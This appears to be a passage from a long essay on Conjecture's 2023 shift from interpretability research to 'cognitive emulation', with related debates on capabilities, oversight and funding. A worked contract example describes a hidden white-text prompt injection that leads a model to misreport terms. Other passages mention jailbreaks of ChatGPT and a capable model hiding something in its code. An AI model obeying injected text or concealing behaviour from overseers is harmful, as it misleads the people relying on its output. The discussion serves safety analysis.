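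Existing state space models did badly on both tasks. H3 therefore includes a short memory of recent tokens, a longer memory, and multiplications that act as gates. In the example, the short memory records that the previous token was "a", and a gate lets the 2 into the longer memory. When "a" appears again, another gate lets the 2 out.

| Model | Induction head task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
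|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The artificial task scores come from two-layer models, and the perplexities come from twelve-layer models with about 125 million parameters.

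H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and transformers, and tasks linked to interpretability guided its design. Interpretability therefore made a real contribution to capabilities, though a smaller one than it first appears. Fu and colleagues trace the associative recall task to a 2016 paper, and they took H3's multiplications from linear attention, an existing variant of attention that needs less computation. A separate part of their work, on running such models quickly on graphics chips, was ordinary engineering.

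The results also weaken the link between performance on the two tasks and performance on language. S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tasks but slightly worse on real text. Only the models with two ordinary attention layers beat the transformer. Adding those layers to Gated State Spaces, without any of H3's new design, lowered its perplexity from 24.0 to 19.8, only 0.2 above H3 with the same layers. Fu and colleagues used the mix of H3 and attention for their larger models, and at 2.7 billion parameters it outperformed GPT-Neo, an earlier open-source model by Black, Leahy and others.

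None of this shows what would have happened without the interpretability research. "Hyena Hierarchy", which introduced a successor to H3, lists research on the mechanistic understanding of transformers among the work that made it possible. Acknowledgements tend to give generous credit, but Hobbhahn and Chan had confirmed with the researchers who wrote the two papers they counted that the induction-head research was a core motivation.

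The case study concluded that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, though they made the risk of publishing harder to dismiss. A commenter added that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that none of those advances, as far as they knew, had reached the best models. This became less reassuring after Mamba, a later design in the same line, which matched good transformers trained with the same amount of computation and generated text more efficiently. Its designers also cited the research on induction heads as an inspiration, but again as one of several.

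The case supports a weaker version of Leahy's premise, that interpretability research can help people build more capable systems even when the researchers don't intend it to. A few architectures inspired by one line of research are not enough to show that most interpretability research would do this, as Leahy had claimed.

Another participant in the discussion made a more general argument for his side. More people work on capabilities than on alignment, and capabilities are easier to improve, so capabilities researchers will find uses for any new insight first. This participant also thought that papers using interpretability for capabilities far outnumbered those using it for alignment. Others named several attempts to use it for alignment, including methods for editing a model's stored facts and for steering it by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Someone also replied that an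 insight might help alignment more even if capabilities are easier to improve. If there are already many ways to improve capabilities but no workable approach to alignment, one more way to improve capabilities may add little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be worth a great deal.

### Whether oversight would follow

The claim about institutions does not depend on H3. Even if interpretability never improved any model, it would do little for safety if nobody acted on its findings. Leahy acknowledged that much of his view was "downstream of lack of coordination" and of the downsides of publishing among competitors. The claim is therefore more about conditions in 2023 than about interpretability itself. A law requiring developers to inspect their models and act on the results would greatly weaken it.

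Keeping interpretability results secret would solve only half of the problem. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* praises the field but gives reasons to keep some of its results secret. Secrecy could stop competitors from using a discovery, but it would not give the laboratory that made the discovery any more incentive to accept oversight.

Interpretability might change those incentives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued on his website that the opacity of AI models makes it hard to find definitive evidence of deception or power-seeking, and therefore hard to rally support for dealing with them. If researchers could show a model planning to deceive its users, governments would have a much stronger reason to act. Leahy took the incentives as given, and this is the most plausible way he could turn out to be wrong about them. But whoever finds the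 evidence would have to publish it, and the people best placed to find it often work for the company that built the model.

Conjecture's own alternative has the same problem, because a company that would not slow down because of an interpretability result has little reason to adopt a safer but slower way of building AI. One participant in the H3 discussion, who recommended cognitive emulation among other approaches, said that the safer approaches become irrelevant unless the faster ones slow down too.

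Leahy called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic "brilliant, but extremely early", with steep hurdles still ahead. But he thought such work was at the time more useful to labs such as Anthropic for "safety-washing" (making a company look safer than it is) than for reducing the risk of catastrophe. He gives no evidence for this comparison in his summary, and it would be hard to test, because the same result can improve both a company's reputation and its knowledge. The charge also concerns what companies do with the research more than its quality, so it could have been true in 2023 and become false later if the tools began to affect decisions about releasing models.

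### Segerie and Casper

Leahy noted that several people seemed to be reaching similar conclusions. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on 17 August 2023, twelve days before Leahy posted his summary. A theory of impact is an account of how research would do good, and Segerie argued against most of the accounts people had offered for interpretability. Someone could accept all his objections and still hope for a better account. Leahy's reasons leave less room for that hope, because they concern what advanced systems and the companies building them would be like, regardless of how researchers intended to use interpretability.

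Stephen Casper commented under Leahy's post that he had come to similar conclusions and had written a series of posts about them. His reasons are more practical than Leahy's. In a parable from the series, one researcher forms a hypothesis about how a faulty image classifier works internally and acts on it, but the hypothesis is imperfect and the classifier starts making a new kind of mistake. Another researcher, who knows nothing about neural networks, sees what is missing from the training data and mostly fixes the fault by adding it. Casper sees interpretability as one engineering tool among others and thinks it must be shown to do the job better.

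Casper and Leahy nearly contradict each other on capabilities. Casper wrote in his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post that methods for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse, and that much mechanistic work might not matter to engineers for either safety or capabilities. If so, Leahy's fear that the research would speed up AI was premature in 2023, though better tools might later justify it. Casper's criticism also allows for continuing to build large trained networks while finding better ways to test and repair them. That approach looks less promising under Leahy's technical argument, because a repaired network would still learn, keep notes and act in a world that its weights do not describe.

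## What cognitive emulation proposed

In its February 2023 post, Conjecture proposed building "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", which it considered far simpler and a useful step towards a full solution. An aligned AGI would serve people's interests even if nobody supervised it, whereas a bounded system only needs a known limit on what it can do. Similarly, a lift's maker can state in advance that it cannot raise more than 600 kilograms, without knowing where the passengers want to go.

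Conjecture called the proposal "naive" in its title and claimed credit mainly for taking existing ideas seriously and combining them. It presented cognitive emulation (CoEm) as a restriction on which AI systems people should build, with five elements:

- emulate the logic of human thinking, not the physics of the brain
- use as little Magic (computation that nobody understands) as possible, and keep track of it
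- predict the system's capabilities and limit them
- stay within the range of human abilities
- make the system easy to direct to new tasks and at least partly willing to accept correction

### Emulating thought, not brains

In computing, an emulator is a program that makes one machine behave like another. For example, an emulator lets a modern laptop run a 1980s console game by responding to the game's instructions as the console would have, even though the laptop's circuits are completely different. Conjecture used "emulation" in this sense. A cognitive emulation (CoEm) would follow the logical steps of a person's thinking, and either a neural network or an ordinary program could carry out each step.

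The post's slogan was that such systems should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A person might move a knight to attack the king and a rook at once, because the king must then move and the rook is lost. A chess CoEm would have to find the move by similar reasoning, and it should lose in ways that a chess teacher would recognise.

The slogan makes two demands, that people can understand the system and that it reasons as they do. Two famous programs fall short of it in different ways. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, meets only the first demand. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had worked out with help from grandmasters. People understood the method, but no person could play that way. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against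 itself, so nobody wrote down what its network looks for. Conjecture mentioned the two programs for a different reason, to admit a drawback. AlphaZero was much stronger and in some sense simpler, while Deep Blue had needed a great deal of specialised human work.

Human chess also involves a lot of Magic. A club player rated about 1400 commented on Conjecture's post that they looked only a few moves ahead, no further than they had as a beginner. They said most of their skill came from "an entirely opaque intuition" about which moves and positions were good, trained by puzzles and games. If so, a chess CoEm might need an opaque component to suggest moves, which explicit steps would then check.

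Conjecture also distinguished CoEms from brain uploads, or "ems", which would simulate particular human brains in physical detail. Suppose engineers scan the brain of a careful, honest accountant and run the scan on a computer. They might trust the copy because they trust the accountant and the scanning method, even though they cannot explain any of the copy's decisions. But if the scan had damaged whatever made her honest, they could not find the fault by inspecting the copy. Conjecture wanted people to be able to understand the finished system, so that their trust would not depend on how it was made.

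### Keeping track of Magic

Conjecture accepted that many useful functions would need some Magic, but it objected to developers' usual practice of gaining new capabilities by putting more computing power into the part they don't understand. The builders of a CoEm would try to shrink that part and record where and why they had relied on it.

They would also have to prevent leaks, which occur when a component does something that its description leaves out. For example, a component that is supposed to translate French into English leaks if it also softens insults. Anyone who uses the translation to decide whether a customer is angry may get the wrong answer, and the description won't explain why.

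Conjecture modeled its handling of leaks on the programming language Rust, and wanted to label Magic the way Rust labels risky code. In an older language such as C, a program can write an eleventh item into a space reserved for ten and silently overwrite something else. Rust prevents such errors by default, and programmers who need more freedom must put the risky code in a block labeled "unsafe". An error inside the block can still damage the rest of the program, but engineers know where to look first.

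The analogy with Rust is weaker on enforcement. Rust's compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects unsafe operations outside a labelled block. Conjecture described no equivalent check for Magic, so developers would apparently have had to notice and label it themselves.

### A trace that users can follow

Leahy discussed the proposal in several interviews. The Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), released on 13 April, covers topics that the post did not, including the demand for human-like AI and whether human data leads to it. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast conversation with Spencer Greenberg released on 22 June, describes a finished CoEm more concretely.

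In that conversation, Leahy imagined someone who can't program asking GPT-4 for a program. The user can't tell whether the code does what they asked or something malicious. They can ask for an explanation, but if they delete it and ask again, they will often get a completely different one, and neither has to reflect how the model produced the code. A CoEm would return the code with a trace, a record of the evidence, reasoning and decisions that actually led to it. The user could "double-click" on any step to see what it was based on.

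A trace differs from an explanation in its causal role. If a model writes its explanation after the code, changing the explanation doesn't change the code. In a trace, each step uses the result of the previous step, so changing one should change what follows. Engineers could test this by altering a recorded step and rerunning the later ones. If the alteration should have changed the answer but didn't, the record would not be a true trace.

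In answer to the question about human data, Leahy said a CoEm would be a software system that included neural networks, not a large network trained on human writing. A network trained on human text may give the answers a person would but compute them in a nonhuman way, just as Nanda's small network used trigonometry to do clock arithmetic.

Leahy believed a full trace was possible because people already produce something like one. He did not know in detail how his own computer worked, but an engineer could show him the processor's plans, and he could read a book on transistor physics or the operating system's source code. Thousands of people had to coordinate to make the computer, so they had to be able to explain each step to one another. He argued that language can carry very little compared with what happens inside a brain, and that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.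 He concluded that the methods people use to do science together must be fairly simple, and that builders could copy them without copying the brain.

Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain and find the justification later. Leahy largely agreed. He guessed that rebuilding human intuition in a clean form would take about 50 years of research, but thought that large language models already captured most of the intuition a CoEm would need. He also thought that people overestimate the role of lone geniuses, because most science and engineering happens on paper, between people and in institutions.

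The computer is good evidence that people can justify a very complicated product in steps that others can check, but weaker evidence that they can invent one that way. The plans for a processor don't include the hunches that led engineers to try one design before another. A system limited to the kind of reasoning in the plans might be able to justify a design it could never have thought of. Leahy's answer was to let language models supply the hunches, which would put Magic at the points where new ideas enter.

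### One contract, reviewed twice

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes how the company meant to build such systems. Developers would divide human reasoning into explicit parts, build the most specific component that could do each, and use language models sparingly. Users could read and edit the resulting workflow.

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from the usual approach. A company refuses contracts that let a supplier raise prices by more than 5 per cent a year or with less than 60 days' notice. A supplier sends it a 60-clause contract. Clause 14 reads: "The Supplier may adjust the Charges on 30 days' notice to reflect increases in its costs."

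An employee could paste the contract and the company's rules into a language model and ask whether to sign. The answer might be that clause 14 breaks both rules, which would be correct, quick and cheap. But if the answer was that the contract was fine, the employee would have to read all 60 clauses to find the mistake, and would still not know whether it came from overlooking clause 14, misreading it or misinterpreting the rules.

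A pipeline in the style of a CoEm would divide the work:

| Step | What does it | Result for clause 14 | Magic? | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the contract into clauses | Ordinary program | A separate piece of text | No | Whether the pieces, put back together, match the original |
| 2. Label each clause "price", "liability", "termination" or "other" | Small language model | "Price" | Yes | The labels, against a lawyer's on a sample of contracts |
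| 3. Find the notice period and the largest increase allowed, and quote the words that set them | Language model | 30 days, no limit | Yes | Whether the quoted words appear in the clause |
| 4. Compare the terms with the company's rules | Ordinary program | Breaks both rules | No | Every line of the rules and the comparison |
| 5. Decide whether to sign | Employee | Asks for a new clause | Partly, since intuition counts | The employee's reasons, and the record of the earlier steps |

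Nobody understands what happens inside the models in steps 2 and 3, but the design limits what they can output. In step 2, the model can return only one of four labels. Each label carries at most 2 bits (log₂ 4 = 2), so the labels for the whole contract carry at most 120 bits. This step cannot send an email or add advice for the employee to the review, though it can still choose the wrong label.

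The company can also measure the error rate of each step. If the model in step 2 misses 2 per cent of price clauses and the model in step 3 misreads 3 per cent of those it receives, about 95 per cent of the clauses (0.98 × 0.97) are found and read correctly, and step 3 is the better place to start improving. The company could measure a single model's error rate just as easily, but that figure would not show where in the reasoning the errors arose.

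A leak could still defeat the checks. If the supplier hid an instruction in white text in clause 14 for automated readers to report 90 days' notice and a limit of 4 per cent, the model in step 3 might follow it. The program that checks quotations would find the words in the clause and accept them. The label "Magic" on step 3 would show the builders where to test for such tricks, but it would not prevent them.

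The pipeline can also miss things that a single model would catch. If clause 2 defines "Charges" as whatever appears in the supplier's current price list, the supplier has another way to raise prices, but step 2 labels the definition "other", so step 3 never examines it. A model that read the whole contract at once might have noticed this. Once a lawyer notices the failure, the builders can trace it to step 2 and add a step that replaces each defined term with its definition. Systems of this kind would at first miss what their designers overlooked and would improve through corrections that people understand, which takes longer than training a bigger network.

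### Ought and other forerunners

Dividing a task into steps that people can check resembles process supervision, which Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, had recommended before Conjecture's post. Developers usually supervise outcomes, scoring a system's final answers and training it to score higher. For a system that predicts whether new drugs will work, they would need many past predictions and would have to wait, perhaps for years, to see which came true. Under process supervision, they would ask the system to find the relevant trials, record how many patients each included, check whether doctors had assigned the treatments at random, and combine the results. Experts could judge each step straight away. Training would also give less reward to tricks that improved the final score without improving the reasoning.

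A reader asked Conjecture whether it considered its approach very similar to Ought's. Conjecture's main additions appear to be limiting capabilities and minimizing Magic. A developer can supervise every step of a process while a very large network carries out each one, but under Conjecture's proposal, the network's size and opacity would count against the design.

Conjecture also listed Chris Olah among its forerunners and, "to a certain degree", the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It did not say which of their ideas it meant. Christiano's most likely contribution is a method in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants, and trains a better assistant on the combined answers. Olah had suggested that people might study a trained network to find out what it had learned, then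 act on that knowledge themselves without putting the network in charge of anything.

### Staying within human experience

Developers can already predict one thing about a larger network, which is roughly how its average error will fall. The relationship is often close to a power law,

error = a · N^(−b)

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants that developers estimate from smaller networks. If b is 0.1, a network ten times larger will have 10^(−0.1), or about 79 per cent, of the error. But an average over all kinds of text does not show whether the new network can write working malware or talk a clerk into resetting a password. Conjecture pointed out that people discovered many of GPT-3's capabilities long after its release. A developer could therefore go from a harmless system to a dangerous one without noticing.

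Conjecture hoped that people who understood a system's parts could predict the whole system's limits. For example, the contract pipeline has no step that contacts the supplier, and anyone who added one would know they were giving the system a new capability.

Conjecture wanted to limit AI systems to roughly human abilities, because people have long experience of how people behave and fail. It argued that laws and institutions assume certain limits. A fraudster, for example, can be in only one place at a time, needs sleep and is usually afraid of prison. An AI system without those limits could get around rules that work reasonably well on people. Conjecture stressed that it did not think humans were inherently aligned, or that human thinking would stay safe under extreme conditions.

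CoEms should therefore be able to replace the people in any scheme without breaking it or drastically changing how it works. Conjecture thought this test would show whether developers were really building CoEms or "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

A CoEm can do a job as well as the person it replaces and still fail the test. Suppose a company requires two employees to approve each payment, and each overlooks 10 per cent of false invoices. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If two copies of one CoEm replace them, and it also overlooks 10 per cent, the copies will tend to overlook the same invoices. Nearly 10 per cent may then get through, almost ten times as many as before. To pass the test, the builders would have to make the two systems differ or keep one human checker.

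In the podcast, Leahy first summarised the goal as systems "as smart as humans and no smarter". Greenberg asked what that could mean when Deep Blue already played chess better than people and ChatGPT had read more than anyone. Leahy conceded the point and said a CoEm was better described as solving problems the way people do. It might still outperform them because it would not need sleep or have emotional problems, but it should not be able to invent any technology that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have. Having a CoEm would be something like having a thousand extra minds to work with, rather than one mind a thousand times more intelligent.

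A CoEm's safety would depend on what directed its abilities as well as on that limit. Earlier in the same conversation, Leahy had said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world, or at least start a world war, and a CoEm that matched his description would have about as much ability.

### Skill without wishes

Leahy answered that a CoEm would not be an agent, meaning a system that pursues its own goals. A person would supply the goals, and the CoEm would supply methods of reasoning. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* also rules out autonomous agents. Conjecture instead planned a larger system that would build a component for any task a person could do, with a human involved throughout.

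In the February post, Conjecture supported this by pointing out that workers will do many kinds of task for pay and that scientists can turn their skills to new questions. Speedrunners, who try to finish video games in record time, put enormous effort into lowering a time that few others care about. Conjecture concluded that people can apply their abilities to almost any goal and are somewhat corrigible (willing to let others redirect or correct them). It expected to reproduce this flexibility while leaving out most emotions, values and desires.

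This is in some tension with the argument about institutions. Workers accept instructions partly because they want their wages, and prison deters people only because they have something to lose. Conjecture listed emotions and self-preservation among the limits that laws assume. A system without desires would lack those restraints, but it would also lack a person's motives for fraud, and its user could correct it by editing its steps, as the lawyer did with the contract pipeline. The law would have to restrain the user, who would still have those motives.

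### The plan and its price

Conjecture saw bounded systems as an intermediate step. It thought researchers could still learn a great deal about alignment from existing models, and should do so before anyone built more powerful ones. It expected working CoEms to speed up research on epistemology, the study of how people come to know things, and on more formal alignment methods that could apply to AI far beyond human ability. The company hoped this approach would end the period of acute risk before anyone deployed the first AGI. The plan depended heavily on this research, since Leahy told Greenberg that he did not know how to build an aligned system or even where to start.

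Conjecture acknowledged that its path to AGI would be slower than the usual one and that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster. It had first described CoEms as designs that limit how intelligent and general a system can become, but corrected this in a footnote to say that they "allow the user to limit" these properties. In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture describes the intended result as a shift from the risk of misalignment to the risk of misuse.

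Leahy was blunter in the podcast, where he said that an aligned system would refuse to shoot its user in the foot, whereas a CoEm would take off the whole leg. Someone could also remove the limits by running a CoEm in a loop, as the program AutoGPT did with GPT-4, and tell it to build advanced nanotechnology. Leahy expected that breaking the safety guarantees would often make the system stronger, which would give people a reason to do it. He therefore thought that anyone who built a CoEm would need security good enough to keep out governments, and should not release it to the public.

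Because Conjecture kept technical details secret, outsiders could not judge whether the plan would work. One reader said the post sounded "like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". In June, Leahy said he was not completely confident that the approach would work as he had described it.

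## How far Conjecture's distrust of trained networks went

Conjecture clearly distrusted trained networks, since it wanted to build systems with as few opaque parts as possible. But its move away from interpretability could have been based on any of four claims, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| No research will ever make large opaque networks trustworthy | A method that lets people explain a large network and predict its behaviour |
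| Researchers will not understand the networks before dangerous systems arrive | Faster interpretability research, or slower progress in AI |
| Developers will not make the networks safe under present incentives | A law or agreement that makes developers inspect their models and act on the results |
| People can trust opaque networks only as small, tracked parts of a larger design | Evidence that people can safely rely on one large network for whole tasks |

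The last three claims are compatible. Anyone who believed that no research would ever work would have no reason to worry about whether research would finish in time.

### Whether the distrust was absolute

In its February 2023 announcement, Conjecture wrote that the dominant way of building AI offered "absolutely no guarantees nor understanding of what is being created". Taken literally, this was an exaggeration, because Conjecture's own researchers had found recognisable themes in a language model's weights three months earlier. But Conjecture was describing current methods, which it loosely defined as large pretrained models with further training on top, and it didn't rule out understanding them better later. The post applies the phrase "intrinsically dangerous" to the practice of making AI as general and powerful as possible, as quickly as possible, rather than to these methods.

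Leahy began just as strongly in his June 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking, saying that people have "no idea" how neural networks work. When Greenberg suggested this might be an exaggeration, Leahy changed it to "basically no idea" and admitted this was not much of a change. He said that if GPT says something strange, nobody can explain why, find the thoughts that led to it or correct them. Researchers can draw graphs and see vague connections, he added, but they have hardly any causal account of how a network reaches its decisions or how it will behave in a new situation.

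As evidence, Leahy borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's point that OpenAI's engineers had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, and Twitter users got around their work in two hours. This is better evidence that OpenAI lacked control than that it lacked understanding, since attackers also break ordinary software whose engineers understand every line. It does support Leahy's narrower complaint that engineers could not find and repair the fault inside the network.

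Leahy then said he thought the problem was solvable. If the greatest physicists gave up string theory and studied neural networks instead, he guessed, they would work it out "in ten years or something". He evidently thought that research might make networks trustworthy. Four months after Conjecture changed its agenda, Leahy, its chief executive, still wanted far more people to study how networks work, even though he had argued in March that explaining a network's weights would not be enough to make an advanced system safe.

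Later in the same conversation, Leahy said he expected many neural networks to learn "alien leaps of logic" that nobody could explain to people in any reasonable sense. This is harder to reconcile with his optimism about physicists, since if he was right, a complete account of such a network might exist and still be useless to its overseers. He may have had different systems in mind, with the physicists studying networks like those of 2023 and the alien reasoning appearing in much more capable ones. He also said networks would learn such reasoning by default unless people built them in a way that prevented it. He may therefore have had almost no trust in very capable networks trained in the usual way, but his distrust did not extend to all networks.

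The announcement also allows for trusting things that nobody understands. Conjecture didn't dispute that people could trust a brain upload because they trusted the process that made it. It also treated people's long experience of one another as grounds for trust, although human intuition is often Magic too. By that reasoning, experience can justify some trust without an explanation, and a new network is worrying because nobody has comparable experience of it.

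Conjecture also advised learning from existing models before anyone built stronger ones, which would make little sense if studying them could teach nothing useful. It named Olah among its forerunners too, but this is weaker evidence, because it could have borrowed an idea from him without expecting his research to succeed.

### Whether understanding would come too late

The claim about time fits Conjecture's view of its own position. In November 2022, Leahy and colleagues judged the company's research by whether it could solve alignment on a short timetable. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, a dated list of posts by and about the company, includes a post called "AGI in sight" that Conjecture published on 18 February 2023, a week before it announced cognitive emulation.

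A staff survey gives some idea of how widely employees shared this expectation. Sala (2023), in *Conjecture internal survey*, reported 23 responses from employees on several teams that April. Respondents estimated how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and how likely AI was to cause the same outcomes for any reason, including deliberate misuse.

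Employees' median answer for loss of control was 70 per cent, and the mean was 59 per cent. For all causes combined, the median was 80 per cent and the mean 71 per cent. Nobody answered below 10 per cent for either. A few much lower answers pulled the means below the medians. Judging by the means, employees attributed about five-sixths of the total risk to loss of control (59 ÷ 71 = 0.83). Cognitive emulation was meant to address that risk, while leaving misuse largely to security and law.

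Eighteen employees also estimated when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each drew a curve of how likely they thought each year was, and the middle years of these curves clustered around 2030 and 2035. Sala thought the Metaculus forecast of 2031 had probably influenced the respondents, so the survey is not good evidence of 18 independent judgements. The extinction questions had no time limit, although Sala suspected that most people had this century in mind.

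Leahy's guess of ten years, counted from mid-2023, gives 2033, which is three years too late for employees who expected AGI in 2030 and two years early for those who expected it in 2035. But his guess assumed that the world's best physicists would all change fields, which nobody expected. With the few researchers available, even employees who expected AGI in 2035 could reasonably doubt that interpretability would be ready in time.

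The survey cannot show why employees thought the risk was so high, because it had no questions about interpretability or opaque networks. Someone might have answered 70 per cent mainly because they thought companies were careless. The survey also took place two months after the announcement, so the answers reflect what people at the company believed after the change, which may not be what led to it. Employees were supposed to allow for the effects of safety work, including their own. If they did, the median employee thought people would probably lose control of AI even with Conjecture's new agenda under way, so the company's adoption of that agenda is poor evidence that the staff were confident in it.

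Lack of time also counts against cognitive emulation, which Conjecture described as a slower way to reach AGI. One reader of Conjecture's post thought dangerous AGI was less than five years away and that such a project would take ten to fifteen. He liked the idea but asked how the company planned to gain the extra years. Leahy's answer in the podcast was to slow AI development through governments and public pressure, which would also give interpretability researchers more time. Short timelines therefore explain why Conjecture was impatient with its interpretability results, but not why it preferred to build a new kind of system.

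### Whether incentives were the real obstacle

In March 2023, Leahy made the political argument that institutions had no incentive to let interpretability restrain them. By June he sounded impatient with talk of incentives. He told Clearer Thinking that people who build dangerous AI and blame their incentives can "just not do it", and that governments exist to stop small groups from imposing such risks on everyone else. Conjecture's leaders made a similar argument that month in a reply to two anonymous critics. They wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors or the market demanded it.

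The two positions are compatible if incentives make careless behaviour likely but not inevitable. A company that earns nothing by delaying a product will usually release it, but its executives can still decide to wait, and a government can order them to. On this view, better incentives might not be enough to make developers use interpretability responsibly. If the people in charge wanted superintelligence for its own sake, they would stop only if they were prohibited from building it or changed their minds.

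This attitude helps explain Conjecture's growing interest in policy. In its first months, the company doubted that it could do much about coordination between AI developers. By November 2022, Leahy and colleagues were more hopeful, partly because other alignment labs had been more willing to work together than they expected. They had also found that many people in machine learning had never heard a strong technical argument for alignment. In the podcast, Leahy said much of his work was talking to policymakers, journalists and the public.

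Leahy's complaints about companies explain much of why he wanted regulation, but they offer little evidence about whether a responsible company could ever rely on a trained network. Distrust of developers is separate from distrust of networks, because careless developers could misuse a system they fully understood, and careful ones might confine an opaque system to harmless work.

### Trust in limited roles

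Cognitive emulation depends on the claim that people can trust opaque networks only as small, tracked parts. Conjecture's distrust was therefore limited. It allowed the finished system to contain some Magic, its term for opaque computation, but not so much that nobody could set limits on its consequences and capabilities.

Conjecture's later descriptions make the same distinction, recommending language models trained for specific, predictable tasks over a single superintelligent model used as a "core 'brain'". *Redefining AI Safety* presents opacity as a practical fault, because people find it hard to trust or debug a system they cannot interpret. That complaint is much milder than Leahy's warnings about extinction, as one would expect on a company's home page, but it leads to the same recommendation.

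Leahy expected large language models to supply most of the intuition in a cognitive emulation, so some of its opaque parts would have billions of parameters and be "small" only in the role they played. A large model would have a small role if it chose between four labels for a contract clause, but a very large one if it read the contract, negotiated with the supplier and paid the bill.

Leahy was also concerned about capable models in narrow roles, such as writing a single program. He gave Clearer Thinking the example of an alien who arrives from the future with GPT-17 and uses it to write a program for you. He advised against running the program unless you had the technical skill to check it, and urged care even then, because a sufficiently capable model might hide something in the code that no person would find. He thought a business might accept not knowing what a chatbot would say until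 someone tried it, but he would not accept this for powerful systems that could write code, use the internet and manipulate people.

His position was therefore roughly that people can use an opaque network if they can limit what it does, check its output and tolerate the harm from its mistakes. These conditions become harder to meet as networks grow more capable. This is why he could rely on existing language models in his own design while treating far more powerful ones as a threat to everyone.

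### Money and products

A company may also change its research because it is short of money. Leahy and colleagues wrote in November 2022 that funding for alignment was heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events". They did not name the events, but FTX had filed for bankruptcy twelve days earlier, and its founder had backed Conjecture and been a major funder of AI safety. They had spent more time than expected approaching the usual alignment funders, and wished they had built products and approached venture capital investors earlier.

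To put this into practice, the company had started a product team and was setting up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, to try out demonstrations on users. It said the product work would use its computing systems without taking resources from research.

Two anonymous critics assessed the results from outside Conjecture in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published on 12 June 2023. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism movement, whose donors fund much AI safety research. They put Conjecture's 2022 funding at about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, and its staff at 22 or more. They estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products, mainly a speech-to-text program called Verbalize. The critics doubted that it was more powerful than free alternatives, though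 they knew of no detailed comparison.

The critics also wrote that Conjecture had turned more towards venture capital because it had largely failed to raise another round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism. If this is right, money had a large influence on the company's direction.

It is less clear that Conjecture had a financial reason to choose cognitive emulation over interpretability. The critics called the new project "incredibly ambitious" and expected it to need huge amounts of effort and talent, while interpretability offered experiments that a few people could finish in two weeks. A company that only wanted to save money could have kept those experiments and dropped cognitive emulation.

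One commercial advantage of cognitive emulation was that businesses might pay for its components. Conjecture later promised to automate "real workflows" with reliable software, which would be more useful to a company that processes contracts than a list of features inside GPT-2. Investors might therefore have found the new agenda easier to support. But Verbalize doesn't seem to have depended on cognitive emulation, and in June 2023 Leahy still thought that a finished system should be kept from the public. The commercial case fits the company's later marketing better than its original announcement.

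Conjecture's leaders called the critique "a hit piece" in a reply that the critics printed with their post. They said that most of it came from confidential discussions with funders in August 2022, that some of it was out of date, and that it did not engage with the company's current direction. The critics answered that more than 90 per cent came from public information and their own impressions. The reply did not address the estimate of product staff, but Conjecture had declined to answer the critique point by point, so its silence neither confirms nor refutes the figure.

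The reply agreed that Conjecture's research output had been weak, and pointed out that the company had already admitted this. In the discussion of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, however, a commenter who had never worked at Conjecture said that its work on singular values and sparse autoencoders had led several independent researchers to change direction. He thought it unfair to judge a company by its early failures when it was looking for a rare big success. A participant called Rohin replied that funders still needed some positive reason to expect a success.

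### One agenda, fewer researchers and more secrecy

In November 2022, Conjecture was drafting a single agenda that still included mechanistic interpretability. Several other elements of that agenda continued in cognitive emulation, which uses language models as components and depends on an account of how people reason. Cognitive emulation may therefore have been a revision of the November plan, with interpretability reduced from a main element to an occasional aid.

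*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reports that many interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left Conjecture after it changed its agenda. On that account, their departures were more likely a result of the cut in interpretability work than a cause of it. But the critique gives no exact dates, and some researchers may have decided to leave before the public announcement. The two people who wrote together as "janus" and had developed the theory of language models as simulators left earlier, in late 2022, which could have weakened a different part of the November plan.

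Conjecture might also have stopped publishing interpretability research because it feared that others would misuse it. On 29 July 2022, the company published a policy on infohazards, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. But the policy evidently allowed interpretability research, since Conjecture's papers on polytopes, singular values and sparse autoencoders all came out over the next five months. Enforcement may have become stricter, since the company promised in November to publish more quickly but withheld most of the technical details of cognitive emulation in February. By June, Leahy was begging everyone in the field to stop publishing.

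Secrecy also makes it harder to tell how much the company's research changed. The critics noted that employees might not know about one another's projects, and that only Leahy had access to all of them. A fall in interpretability posts could therefore mean that the work had become private. So many interpretability researchers left that this is unlikely to be the full explanation, but Conjecture could have continued some of the work inside its new project, as one reader of its announcement had guessed.

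### What a change of agenda reveals

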